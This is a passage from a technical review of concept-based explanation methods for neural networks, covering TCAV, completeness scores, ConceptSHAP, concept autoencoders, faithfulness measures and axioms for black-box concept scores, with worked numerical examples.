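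Their attempts to repair networks are better evidence. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma images in a set of skin photographs, so that the network would learn the timestamp as a shortcut. They then retrained the network with a penalty on its sensitivity along the timestamp's CAV. On test images that all had timestamps, VGG16's accuracy was 28% before the repair, 30% to 37% after repair with classifier-based CAVs, and 69% with the pattern-based one. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 82% to 80%. The pattern-based CAV did worse than a logistic regression CAV in a ResNet18 trained to estimate age from hand X-rays, giving 67% on the altered images compared with 74%.

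Classifier-based CAVs were better at detecting the concept in pictures, which is what they are trained to do. More recently, Wenkmann and Garreau found in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the different methods gave very similar CAVs, so the choice may matter less in some layers than in others. In theory, the two directions coincide when activations vary equally in all directions around their means.

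### Changes that preserve distance

Crabbé and van der Schaar proved a narrower invariance for concept activation regions that use a radial kernel. The TCAR score stays the same under any isometry, which is a change to the layer that preserves the distance between every pair of points, such as a rotation, reflection or shift. A radial kernel's values depend only on these distances, so they don't change, and the support vector machine puts every input on the same side of the boundary as before.

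This is a sensible property, but TCAV usually has it too. When the layer rotates, the classifier's normal and the gradient rotate together, so their dot product does not change. (A lasso classifier is an exception, because it favours weights of exactly zero, and a rotation changes which weights are zero.)

The guarantee also does not extend to the rescaled layer. Suppose a photograph has activations (0, 0), the nearest striped example is at (1, 0) and the nearest plain one is at (0, 1.5). The photograph is closer to the striped example. Doubling the first unit moves the striped example to (2, 0), which makes the plain one closer. The photograph can then fall outside the striped region even though the network's output is the same.

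### Layers, related concepts and position

Choosing a different layer of a network also splits the same f differently, so TCAV scores can conflict within a single model. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) shows that CAVs in two layers can have the same effect on every input only if the part of the network between the layers is linear, apart from a component that repeats exactly whenever the activations move by one CAV. Trained networks are unlikely to meet this condition.

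They looked for conflicts between layers in ResNet-50, an image classifier, and in networks trained on Elements, a dataset of artificial images of coloured and textured shapes. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, although linear classifiers could detect shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer. To measure how common this was, they scored each pair of concept and class from 0, if the layers split evenly between positive and negative influence, to 1, if all layers agreed. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for ResNet-50. Most layers therefore agreed, but 23% of the Elements scores and 14% of the ResNet-50 scores were 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest. They recommend computing CAVs at several layers, which would expose a conflict but not show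 which layer's result to trust.

A CAV can also represent more than the concept it is labelled with. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement and produced it by changing the training images. When every colour appeared equally often with every shape, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association. When only triangles could be red, these CAVs were somewhat similar, and when red and triangular always occurred together, they were nearly the same. Colours that exclude each other had opposing CAVs, so the CAV for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green".

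In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. That is a reasonable guess, but the accuracy doesn't prove it, because every red shape in these images was a triangle and a network that treated red as extra evidence would have made no additional mistakes. Testing the network on images of striped red squares would show whether it used red this way.

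Position can become part of a CAV in the same way. If the stripes in the example pictures are always on the left, the CAV has almost no weight in the part of the layer that corresponds to the right. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", a CAV for stripes on the left scored high, while one for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from chance. This is useful to an analyst who wants to know whether the network relies on position, but it can mislead one whose example pictures all happen to show the concept in the same place. Nicolson and colleagues suggest checking for this by plotting the CAV's length at each position in the layer.

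### Which examples, and how many

The contrast pictures affect a CAV as much as the pictures of the concept do. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect melanoma and built CAVs for the features dermatologists look for. With random skin images as the contrast set, the concept classifiers were only 50–65% accurate. Using images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature raised accuracy to 60–75%. Classifiers for irrelevant details such as rulers and dark corners were 80–90% accurate. Some of the medical CAVs were thus close to arbitrary directions. Ramaswamy and colleagues found more generally that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain, and advise using only concepts that are easy to learn.

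The particular random sample matters even when the type of contrast set is fixed. In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) built 50 CAVs for "tail", each with a different random seed, and used each to retrieve pictures of cats. The share of cat pictures the CAVs retrieved ranged from 18% to 86%, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. Pushing the two sets of examples further apart and averaging ten classifiers reduced the standard deviation to 6.4 points. The contrast examples were random numbers, not photographs, which may have made the original CAVs less stable than usual.

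Wenkmann and Garreau have since worked out how this variation depends on the number of random examples, N. With the concept examples fixed, the variances of the CAV and the sensitivity S(x) both fall in proportion to 1/N. They confirmed this rate for the CAV on images, tables, text and combinations of images and text.

The TCAV score often doesn't improve in this way, because near-zero sensitivities can still change sign together. If 30% of the zebra photographs have such sensitivities, the score can jump from 0.5 to 0.8. In many of their experiments, which used up to 300 random examples, the score's variance fell at first and then levelled off. In theory the variance levels off permanently only if some sensitivities tend to exactly zero, but at these sample sizes near-zero values have much the same effect.

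Averaging the scores of s independent runs divides the variance by s. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend splitting a fixed supply of random examples among several runs to get a stable TCAV score. To get a stable CAV, which matters when the analyst wants to use it to repair a network, they recommend one large sample and the difference of means, which had the lowest variance for a given computing time.

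None of this makes the score correct. In the rescaling example, every run could give a score of 1 for the first network and 0 for the second.

### What moves a black-box score

Scores computed from predictions and labels avoid the problems that come from using a layer, but they still depend on the labels and the population. Sampling error is the easiest to control. Each product ŷ(x)c(x) lies between −1 and +1, so with 400 independently chosen inputs the standard error of the average is at most 0.05. The standard error keeps shrinking as the sample grows, because the model's prediction for a given input does not change from run to run.

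A larger sample does not reduce the effect of label errors. If a labeller gets a random share e of yes/no labels wrong, the average product is multiplied by 1 − 2e. Suppose "stripes" has a true score of 0.6 and "mane" has one of 0.5, and the labeller is wrong about stripes 20% of the time and about manes 5% of the time. The measured scores are 0.36 and 0.45, so "mane" now ranks above "stripes". Errors that are not random can raise a score. For example, if a labelling model tends to label anything shaped like a zebra as striped, the classifier's predictions will agree with the "stripes" labels more often than they would if the labels were correct.

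Changing the population can affect a concept score as much as rescaling affected TCAV. Suppose a classifier predicts "zebra" only for striped animals. On 50 zebras and 50 plain horses, prediction and concept always agree, so the score is 1. If we add 100 pictures of striped shirts, which the classifier correctly rejects, each contributes −1 and the score falls to 0.

This change is easier to defend than TCAV's, because each score is correct for its own population. The analyst also chooses the population and can report it, whereas no one could tell the two rescaled networks apart by their outputs. But a poorly chosen population can hide real differences between models. A second classifier that labels every striped picture a zebra, including the shirts, also scores 1 on the zebras and horses. When the population includes the shirts, the first classifier scores 0 and the second scores 1.

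## Whether concepts account for a prediction: completeness and Shapley values

A concept score can stay the same under every harmless change to the network and still leave most of the model's behaviour unexplained. An analyst might find ten concepts with high TCAV scores for "zebra" when the network relies mainly on an eleventh that nobody tested. Completeness criteria therefore evaluate the concepts as a set, measuring either how well the set alone predicts the model's output or whether the concepts' contributions add up to that output.

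### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues, in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), measured completeness by making the network predict from concept information alone. They start with k concept vectors in a chosen layer. For each part of an input, such as a patch of a picture, they take the dot product of its activations with every concept vector. They set dot products below a threshold to 0, because a low value means only that the part is unlike the concept. After scaling, the values for all the parts form a vector v(x), which is the concept information the network predicts from.

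A small network D converts v(x) back into activations for the layer, and the rest of the original network, g, turns these into a prediction. The completeness score is

η = (max_D P[g(D(v(x))) gives y] − a₀) / (P[f(x) gives y] − a₀)

where y is the input's true class and a₀ is the accuracy of random guessing. To approximate the maximum, they train D to make these predictions as accurate as possible.

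Subtracting a₀ gives a useless set of concepts a score of 0. Suppose a network separates zebras from horses with 90% accuracy, or 70% using the concepts alone. The ratio of these accuracies is 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78, but guessing gives 50% accuracy, so a₀ = 0.5 and the completeness score is (0.7 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5.

Yeh and colleagues keep g rather than train a new classifier directly on v(x). This ties the score to the model under study, whereas a new classifier might solve the task differently. It also leaves much less to train.

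They illustrate the need for a joint score with a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of concepts is present. Each concept occurs in half of the inputs, independently of the others. Knowing which concepts are present is enough to predict the output perfectly, so the full set has a completeness score of 1. If any one concept is left out of the set, the rest predict the output no better than chance, and the score is 0. A method that examines concepts one at a time could easily miss all of them.

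The formula's weakness is that it compares predictions with the true class y, not with the model's output f(x). Suppose a two-class model and its concept-only version are each right on 80% of inputs but are never wrong on the same input. The completeness score is then 1, although the two disagree on 40% of inputs. Kůr and colleagues avoid this by measuring how well the concepts recover f(x).

A high completeness score also doesn't require concepts that anyone can understand, since enough arbitrary directions would preserve nearly all the information in the layer. To address this, Yeh and colleagues' method for discovering concepts looks for vectors that give a high score, but also rewards each vector for lying close to a group of similar patches and for differing from the other vectors.

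In their 2020 test with artificial pictures of 15 shapes, only five shapes affected the correct answer. People who looked at the patches closest to each discovered concept identified all five. With concepts from two standard techniques, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, they identified fewer than four on average. On photographs of animals, ten people chose which of three patches belonged with a concept. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 60% for k-means and 27% for PCA, but the test covered only three concepts per method.

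### Dividing the score among concepts

A completeness score of 0.8 for stripes and legs together does not show how much each of them matters. Yeh and colleagues divide it with ConceptSHAP, which applies Shapley values to the concepts. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a group among its members. For concept i in a set K of k concepts, it is

sᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ K∖{i}} [|S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] × [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)]

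The first bracket is the share of all orders of the concepts in which exactly the members of S come before concept i. The second is the amount that concept i adds to a group S that lacks it. The sum is therefore the average amount that concept i adds when the concepts join one by one in random order.

Suppose the completeness score is 0 with no concepts, 0.6 with stripes, 0.4 with legs and 0.8 with both.

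| Order | Added by stripes | Added by legs |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes, then legs | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Legs, then stripes | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the score that satisfies four axioms. In terms of concepts, they are:

- Efficiency: the concepts' scores add up to the completeness score of the full set, minus that of the empty set. Here 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.
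- Symmetry: two concepts that add the same amount to every group of other concepts get the same score.
- Dummy: a concept that adds nothing to any group gets 0.
- Additivity: if the quantity to be divided is the sum of two others, each concept's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

Additivity is the least intuitive of the four, but it is useful when completeness is measured separately for each class. Yeh and colleagues define a class's completeness score by restricting the numerator to inputs of that class. The overall score is the average of these scores, weighted by class size. Additivity guarantees that a concept's overall ConceptSHAP score is the same weighted average of its class-specific scores.

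Shapley values depend on which concepts are in the set, so they are less objective than their uniqueness makes them sound. Suppose the analyst adds "black-and-white pattern", which carries exactly the same information as "stripes". A group with either or both of them then has the value it would have had with just stripes. All three concepts now get a score of 0.27. The score for stripes has fallen by almost half and equals the score for legs, although the model and the pictures are the same and all four axioms still hold. In practice, Yeh and colleagues found 70 concepts for the animal photographs and removed 17 because they closely resembled others.

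Computing the scores exactly is also difficult, because k concepts form 2ᵏ groups. The remaining 53 concepts form about nine quadrillion groups, so an analyst has to estimate the scores from a sample.

Yeh and colleagues also explained a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Four concepts gave a completeness score of 0.97. The two that represented negative language had ConceptSHAP scores of 0.280 and 0.306, and the two that represented mostly positive language had scores of 0.174 and 0.141. These four scores add up to 0.901, not 0.97. Exact Shapley values always satisfy efficiency, so the gap must come from how the values were estimated or from an empty set that did not score 0.

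In the same experiment, Yeh and colleagues added five typical phrases for one concept to the end of every test review. Phrases for the first negative concept ("wasting my time") lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, while phrases for the second ("just too dumb") lowered it only to 0.364. Random sentences lowered it to 0.498. Yet the second concept had the higher ConceptSHAP score. Yeh and colleagues suggest that it helps to identify mildly negative reviews, which the first concept misses. This is plausible because a concept's ConceptSHAP score depends on how much its information improves accuracy, and a concept can change the output a lot while adding little information that the others lack.

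### Concepts as a code for the layer

ConceptSHAP divides an accuracy measured over many inputs among the concepts, so it cannot explain why the network gave one photograph a zebra logit of 6. To explain that logit, the analyst needs a formula that connects the concepts in the photograph to the network's output.

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows such a connection in methods that discover concepts automatically. These methods approximate a picture's activations as a weighted sum of concept vectors, for instance 3 times a "stripes" vector plus 1 times a "grass" vector. The concept vectors form a dictionary, and the weights describe the picture in terms of it. The methods differ mainly in the restrictions they place on the sum. K-means allows only one concept per activation vector, PCA requires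 the concept vectors to be at right angles to each other, and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers.

No restriction is best in every respect. In ResNet-50, Fel and colleagues found that PCA reconstructed the activations most accurately, with a relative error of 0.54, compared with 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. But PCA's concepts changed the most when they repeated the analysis on different subsets of the pictures.

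A concept can help to reconstruct the layer's activations without affecting the prediction, as "grass" might in a photograph of a St Bernard on a lawn. Fel and colleagues therefore measure importance in a second step, by applying ordinary feature-attribution methods to each concept's weight as if the weights were the model's inputs. One such method takes the gradient with respect to a weight, which is the directional derivative that TCAV uses.

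This gives each picture its own explanation. Fel and colleagues recorded the most important concept for each photograph that a network classified as a lemon. Peel texture was the most important in 90% of them. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time. The explanations also helped make sense of individual mistakes, such as an orange that the network classified as a lemon because of its peel.

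Kůr and colleagues generalise this arrangement. An encoder E converts the layer's activations into concept values, C(x) = E(r(x)), and a decoder D converts these back into activations. Together they form a concept autoencoder. If the rest of the network runs on the reconstructed activations, the result is a second model,

f_A(x) = g(D(E(r(x)))) = γ(C(x)),

where γ = g∘D is called the decoded head. The concept values determine f_A completely, whereas f can also use whatever the encoder discards.

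### From reconstruction error to completeness

Kůr and colleagues define three errors, each a root mean square over the inputs:

- The reconstruction error measures the distance between the activations r(x) and their reconstruction D(E(r(x))).
- The fidelity error measures the distance between the outputs f(x) and f_A(x).
- The completeness error is the smallest distance from f(x) that any function of the concept values can achieve.

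The completeness error cannot exceed the fidelity error, because γ is a function of the concept values and the best such function does at least as well as γ.

To connect the fidelity error to the reconstruction error, they assume that g is Lipschitz. This means that for some constant L, moving the activations by a distance d never changes the output by more than L × d. For each input, the activations move by the distance between r(x) and its reconstruction, so the output changes by at most L times that distance. Squaring both sides, averaging over the inputs and taking the square root gives

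completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

The last step can be far from tight. For example, let g(z) = 3z₁ + 4z₂, for which L = 5. If the reconstruction is off by (0.3, 0.4), a distance of 0.5, the output changes by 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5, which equals L × 0.5. An error of (0.4, −0.3) has the same length but changes the output by 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.

An accurate reconstruction ensures that the concept values contain nearly everything needed for the prediction, but a poor one doesn't show that anything needed is missing, since the lost information may be irrelevant, like the lawn behind the St Bernard. Accurate reconstruction also doesn't restrict what the concepts mean. An encoder that copies every unit of the layer has no reconstruction error, yet its "concepts" are just the original units. Kůr and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of the concepts needs separate evaluation.

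TCAV and concept activation regions fall outside these results, because they have no decoder.

### When the contributions add up

Attribution completeness concerns one input at a time. Let v = C(x) be the concept values for a photograph, and let b = γ(0) be the output when all of them are zero. The contributions φᵢ are complete if b + Σφᵢ equals the model's output. Kůr and colleagues compare three ways to compute them:

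- Insertion starts with all the values at zero, puts in concept i alone and records the rise in output.
- Occlusion starts with all the values in place, sets concept i to zero and records the drop.
- Gradient-times-input multiplies the value of concept i by the slope of γ with respect to it.

The three agree when γ is affine, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of the concept values. Take γ(v) = 1 + 2v₁ + 3v₂ and a photograph with v = (2, 3), which gives an output of 14. For the first concept, insertion gives γ(2, 0) − 1 = 4, occlusion gives 14 − γ(0, 3) = 4, and gradient-times-input gives 2 × 2 = 4. All three give 9 for the second concept, and 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. For any affine γ, each contribution is the concept's weight times its value, whether or not the other concepts are present, because their terms cancel when one output is subtracted from the other.

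This case is common, because most discovery methods have an affine decoder and the last step from activations to logits is also affine. It does not extend to probabilities, because the softmax function that produces them is not affine.

Now let γ(v) = v₁v₂, so that the output depends on both concepts being present. Then γ(2, 3) = 6, and b is 0.

| Method | First concept | Second concept | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
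| Insertion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Gradient-times-input | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 12 |

Insertion gives both concepts a score of zero because neither has any effect alone. Occlusion credits each concept with the whole output because removing either one reduces the output to zero, so the scores add up to twice the output. Shapley values average each concept's contribution over the two orders in which the concepts can be added, which gives each concept 3, and these scores add up to the output.

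Kůr and colleagues use the curvature of γ to bound the size of such failures. If the slope of γ changes by at most M per unit of distance, the gap between f_A and the summed contributions is at most M times the root mean square of ‖C(x)‖². In the example, M is 1 and ‖v‖² is 4 + 9 = 13, so the bound is 13, while all three methods are off by 6. The total error against the original model is at most this bound plus the fidelity error.

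For the affine case, Fel and colleagues had already proved a kind of optimality. They ranked concepts by importance, set them to zero in that order and recorded how fast the class score fell. In the last hidden layer, no ranking does better than the one from occlusion, gradient-times-input, integrated gradients or RISE, a method that averages the output over random masks. (Their derivation gives integrated gradients an extra factor of ½, which appears to be a mistake. The slope is constant here, so its average along the path is just the slope. The ranking is unaffected.)

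The theorem is limited because its test removes a concept by setting the concept's value to zero, which is also how occlusion computes importance. The theorem shows that these methods correctly predict the effect of that operation, but not that they predict how the network would respond to a photograph of a zebra without stripes.

### How tight the bounds are in practice

Kůr and colleagues tested their results on a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. For each of three random seeds, they drew 25,000 photographs, used half to fit the concepts and measured the errors on the other half. They compared PCA, NMF, k-means, an autoencoder with a curved decoder and a sparse autoencoder, which is a small network trained to reconstruct activations from few active units. Each method produced 5, 25 or 50 concepts, both at the last hidden layer and at the end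 of the last convolutional stage, just before the network averages its activations over the photograph.

The fidelity error was 25% to 27% of its upper bound at the last hidden layer and 9% to 11% at the earlier layer. The method and the number of concepts barely affected these ratios. The bound describes the worst case, in which every reconstruction error points in the direction to which the output is most sensitive, but the actual errors were spread over many directions. At the earlier layer, errors in different parts of the image also partly cancelled when the network averaged them.

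The completeness error was harder to assess because nobody can try every function of the concept values. Kůr and colleagues trained new heads on these values, and the best one reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9%. This suggests that most of the error comes from information missing from the concept values, although a better head might still exist.

For the four affine decoders, the contributions computed by insertion, by occlusion and by gradient-times-input each added up to the output of f_A with an error below 0.00002. But f_A differed from the original network by about 6 on the logit of the predicted class. That is a large error, since raising one logit by 6 multiplies the odds of its class by about 400. An analyst who checked only whether the contributions added up to the output of f_A would have missed it.

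With the curved decoder, the bound on the total error was some 250 to 700 times larger than the error itself, so the guarantee was almost useless. The gradient-times-input contributions always summed to within 0.25 of f_A, but with 50 concepts the sum was off by as much as 3.5 for insertion and 4.5 for occlusion. Adding concepts made f_A more faithful to the network but did not consistently improve the attributions. For insertion, the total error hardly changed, because the contributions summed less closely to f_A as the reconstruction improved.

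### A stricter test of faithfulness

The reconstruction also raises the question of what an explanation includes. A user typically sees a few concepts with importance scores, but not the decoder or the layers after it. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), argue that researchers have overstated the faithfulness of discovered concepts because their evaluations rely partly on these hidden components. One of their examples is the completeness score, which uses a trained network to get from concepts to predictions and does not use the importance scores.

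Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), predicts each class's logit by multiplying each concept's value by its importance and summing the results. It then compares these predictions with the original network's outputs for all classes, using the average error in the logits and half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities. The second measure is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

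To test the measures, they used a ResNet-50 that recognises the 101 object categories of the Caltech-101 dataset. They built an exact explanation from the network's last layer, with one concept per class. Each concept's direction was the class's weight vector, and its importance was the length of that vector. They then randomised the importances, and finally the directions as well. A good measure should give zero error for the exact explanation and a larger error as more of it is randomised. The table gives the error in the probabilities. ICE is a discovery method based on NMF. Its measure reconstructs the activations and runs the last layer on them.

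| Measure | Exact explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's, trained on class probabilities | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ConceptSHAP's, trained on logits | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| ICE's | 0 | 0 | 0.882 |
| SURF | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

Only SURF behaved as it should. ConceptSHAP's measure, in the version closest to the original, rated a fully random explanation far above the exact one. It reproduced the network's top class for 9% of pictures with the exact explanation and 98% with the random one, but the average error in the logits grew from 2 to 168.

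The comparison was somewhat unfair to ConceptSHAP. Yeh and colleagues feed the values of all the concepts into D together, but in this test D had to reconstruct a whole layer from a single number, the value of the concept for the class in question. With all 101 values, D would have had the network's logits (apart from a known constant) and might have done much better. SURF's perfect score for the exact explanation was also guaranteed, because its formula has the same form as the network's last layer. The result for random importances is more informative. ICE's measure could not detect them because neither it nor the completeness score uses the importances.

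Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven discovery methods, with five concepts per class. The sparse autoencoder did best, with an error of 0.195 in the probabilities. ICE reproduced the network's top class for 98.9% of pictures, but its error was 0.628, so matching the top class shows little about the rest of the output. ConceptSHAP had an error of 0.882 and matched the top class for only 6.3% of pictures. For a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, the sparse autoencoder's explanation differed from the network's estimate by 3.67 years on average, while the network's estimates differed from people's true ages by 5.14 years.

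The ranking changed somewhat when Kumar and Ahuja repeated the classification test on an older network, VGG11. The sparse autoencoder still had the lowest error, but that error rose to 0.567. Adding concepts did not reliably improve the results. In the first network, only two related methods, which represent each concept by several directions, improved steadily, and they soon levelled off.

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the networks tested. That conclusion depends on whether users combine concepts and importances as SURF does. ConceptSHAP's importances are shares of an accuracy, and ICE's are TCAV scores, so neither was designed to be a weight in a sum that yields a logit. A method can therefore rank concepts sensibly and still fail this test. But a user who sees numbers next to concepts will probably read them as weights, and these results show that doing so can be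 badly misleading. SURF also works only at the last layer, where a weighted sum is the correct form, so it can't determine whether the methods are faithful at earlier layers.

### Whether contributions should add up

Even an explanation whose attributions add up exactly may not answer an auditor's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved this for features in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as Shapley values and integrated gradients. Linear means roughly that the attributions for a sum of models are the sums of their attributions. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at basic questions about the model, such as whether a small increase in a feature raises or lowers the output.

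A case with a single concept shows why. Suppose the concept is stripes, with value 1 in a photograph and 0 at the baseline. One model computes γ(v) = v and another computes γ(v) = 3v − 2v². Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the photograph, so completeness requires the contribution to be 1 in both. But if the stripes fade slightly, to v = 0.9, the first model's output falls to 0.9 and the second's rises to 1.08. The contribution doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the outputs at the baseline and for the original photograph.

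The theorem shows that such models exist, but not how often trained networks resemble the second one. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what question to answer, then querying the model directly. One extra evaluation would be enough to answer the question about the faded stripes.

Completeness can also be too restrictive when each concept gets only a single contribution. For the product v₁v₂, completeness and symmetry lead to 3 and 3, the same contributions as for the model 1.5v₁ + v₂, in which each concept works alone. An explanation that reported 0 for each concept and 6 for the pair would also add up, and it would show that the concepts work only in combination. In the earlier example, stripes alone were worth 0.6 and legs 0.4, with an overlap of −0.2 between them. ConceptSHAP's values of 0.5 and 0.3 do not show this overlap. The number of interactions to report grows quickly,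 though, and ten concepts already have 45 pairs. An auditor who only needs to know which concept matters most may not need an explanation that adds up.

Much of this theory carries over from features to concepts without change. The Shapley axioms apply to any set of players in which each group has a value. For a group of concepts, that value could be a black box's output for pictures in which the analyst has hidden all the other concepts, so it need not come from inside the network. Feng and colleagues have also rewritten the completeness score as conditional averages of predictions and concept labels.

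The impossibility theorem also holds with γ as the model and the concept values as its features, provided that γ can be curved enough. It does not apply when γ is known to be affine. In that case, dividing a concept's contribution by its value gives the concept's weight, which determines how the output responds to any change in that value. Simple contributions are therefore both complete and informative about γ only at the last layer, although they still describe f_A and not f.

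This last difference does not arise with features, because all the pixels together determine the model's output, while a list of concepts usually leaves something out. Some methods treat the remainder of the layer as one more concept so that the contributions add up to the output. Kumar and Ahuja point out that users cannot interpret this remainder, so they set it to zero in their benchmark. Complete contributions are therefore easy to obtain, but they are of little use to an auditor if the method credits most of the output to the remainder.

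## Three axioms for a score computed from predictions and concept labels

An auditor with only black-box access has a set of images, the model's yes/no prediction ŷ(x) for each image, and a concept label c(x) for each, but cannot reconstruct a layer or treat the rest of the layer as another concept. In January 2024, Feng and colleagues worked out what form a concept score can take if it uses only this information. Their score M depends on the predictions, the concept labels and p(x), the share of the population that image x represents. In a set of 1,000 equally weighted images, every p(x) is 0.001. They require M to satisfy three axioms: linearity, recursivity and similarity.

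### From two axioms to a weighted sum

Linearity requires the score to be a sum with one term per image:

M = Σₓ m(ŷ(x), c(x), p(x))

The function m is the same for every image, so what the stripes in one photograph add to the score cannot depend on the other photographs. Training losses in machine learning usually have this form, and Feng and colleagues point out that TCAV also adds up its results image by image. A rank correlation between predictions and labels would violate the axiom, because an image's rank depends on the rest of the set. (The linearity in the impossibility theorem of the previous section concerned sums of models, not sums over images.)

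Recursivity resembles an axiom for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. Suppose an analyst replaces a photograph of probability 0.3 with two photographs of probabilities 0.1 and 0.2 that have the same prediction and concept label as the original. Recursivity requires M to stay the same. Without this axiom, an analyst could change a score just by storing duplicates. For example, m = p²ŷc satisfies linearity, but if the prediction and label agree, the split would lower the photograph's contribution from 0.09 to 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

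To see what recursivity implies, fix the prediction and the label and write m(p) for short. The split leaves all the other terms in the sum alone, so they cancel, and what remains is

m(p₁ + p₂) = m(p₁) + m(p₂).

This property, additivity, makes m proportional to p for every fraction a/b between 0 and 1:

1. Splitting a probability of 1 into b equal parts gives m(1) = b × m(1/b), so m(1/b) = m(1)/b.
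2. Joining a of these parts gives m(a/b) = a × m(1/b) = (a/b) × m(1).

The value m(1) still depends on the prediction and the label. Writing it as s(ŷ(x), c(x)) gives

M = Σₓ p(x) s(ŷ(x), c(x)).

The derivation covers only rational probabilities. Extending it to irrational p requires a further assumption, such as continuity, because some very erratic functions are additive but not proportional to p. This hardly matters in practice, since in a set of n equally weighted images every probability is a multiple of 1/n.

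Under this formula, M depends on the population only through the total probability of each combination of prediction and label. An audit of one class and one yes/no concept has four such combinations, so it needs only a table of four probabilities, and M is a weighted sum of them.

### Similarity and the three measures

Under the similarity axiom, s should be high when the prediction and the label are close and low when they are far apart. Feng and colleagues allow any similarity function and suggest the product ŷ(x)c(x) as a natural choice. This product gives the symmetric measure E[ŷ(x)c(x)].

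Measuring closeness by the absolute difference |ŷ − c| instead would rank all concepts in the same order. This is because ŷ is always +1 or −1 and c lies between them, which makes |ŷ − c| equal to 1 − ŷc.

Feng and colleagues add two measures for analysts who want to focus on a class or on a concept:

- The class-conditioned measure, E[c(x) | ŷ(x) = 1], is the average concept label among the images that the model assigns to the class.
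- The concept-conditioned measure, E[ŷ(x) | c(x) ≥ θ], is the average prediction among the images whose concept label reaches a threshold θ. For a yes/no concept, these are simply the images that show the concept.

To estimate the symmetric measure, the analyst draws images from the population, multiplies each prediction by its label and averages the products. For the conditional measures, the analyst averages over only the images that meet the condition. None of these estimates requires training a CAV or decoder.

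Suppose the class is "zebra", the concept is "stripes", and the analyst has 1,000 images.

| | Striped | Not striped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted zebra | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not predicted zebra | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The prediction and label agree on 90 + 840 = 930 images and disagree on 70, so the symmetric measure is (930 − 70)/1,000 = 0.86. The class-conditioned measure is (90 − 10)/100 = 0.80, and the concept-conditioned measure is (90 − 60)/150 = 0.20.

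Adding 1 to a score and halving the result turns it into a percentage. Prediction and label agree on 93% of the images, 90% of the predicted zebras are striped, and the model predicts "zebra" for 60% of the striped images. That 60% corresponds to a score of only 0.20, but it is six times the rate for all images, which is 10%. The conditional measures are hard to interpret without an overall rate for comparison.

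The class-conditioned and concept-conditioned measures take less work to compute, though. The class-conditioned measure needs concept labels for only 100 of the 1,000 images, which matters when people do the labelling. But both have larger standard errors, about 0.06 for the class-conditioned measure and 0.08 for the concept-conditioned one, compared with about 0.02 for the symmetric measure.

### How much the axioms settle

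Feng and colleagues' axioms allow many different scores, whereas the Shapley axioms allow only one way to divide a completeness score. For a yes/no concept, s has four values, one per cell, and similarity requires only that the two values for agreement be higher than the two for disagreement. An analyst could set s to 1 when class and concept are both present, 0 when both are absent and −1 when only one is present. All three axioms would still hold, but the score for stripes would be (90 − 70)/1,000 = 0.02 instead of 0.86.

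The two conditional measures don't belong to this family, because they divide by the size of a group. Suppose a model predicts "zebra" for 100 images in one set of 1,000, all of them striped, so the class-conditioned measure is 1. In another set of 1,000, it predicts "zebra" for 900 images, none of them striped, so the measure is −1. For the combined set, any score of the form Σp(x)s would be the average of the two, 0, but the class-conditioned measure is (100 − 900)/1,000 = −0.8.

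Feng and colleagues mention this division as a normalisation, but it makes a photograph's contribution depend on how many others the model assigns to the class. The measure still satisfies recursivity, because splitting a photograph in two changes neither the sum nor the size of the group. It satisfies similarity only for the part of the table that covers images the model assigns to the class. If the model rejected 600 striped images instead of 60, prediction and concept would disagree far more often, but the class-conditioned measure would still be 0.80.

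Defining the population as the images the model classifies as zebras would restore linearity, but the population would then depend on the model. An auditor comparing two models on the same dataset would be scoring them on different images.

### Agreement about what is absent

The symmetric measure satisfies all three axioms strictly, but it counts images that lack both the predicted class and the concept as agreement. Suppose none of the 100 predicted zebras appears with a bicycle, and 10 other images show one. The prediction and the label disagree on these 110 images and agree on the other 890, so "bicycle" scores 0.78. If hooves were visible in all 100 predicted zebras and in 150 other images, "hooves" would score only 0.70.

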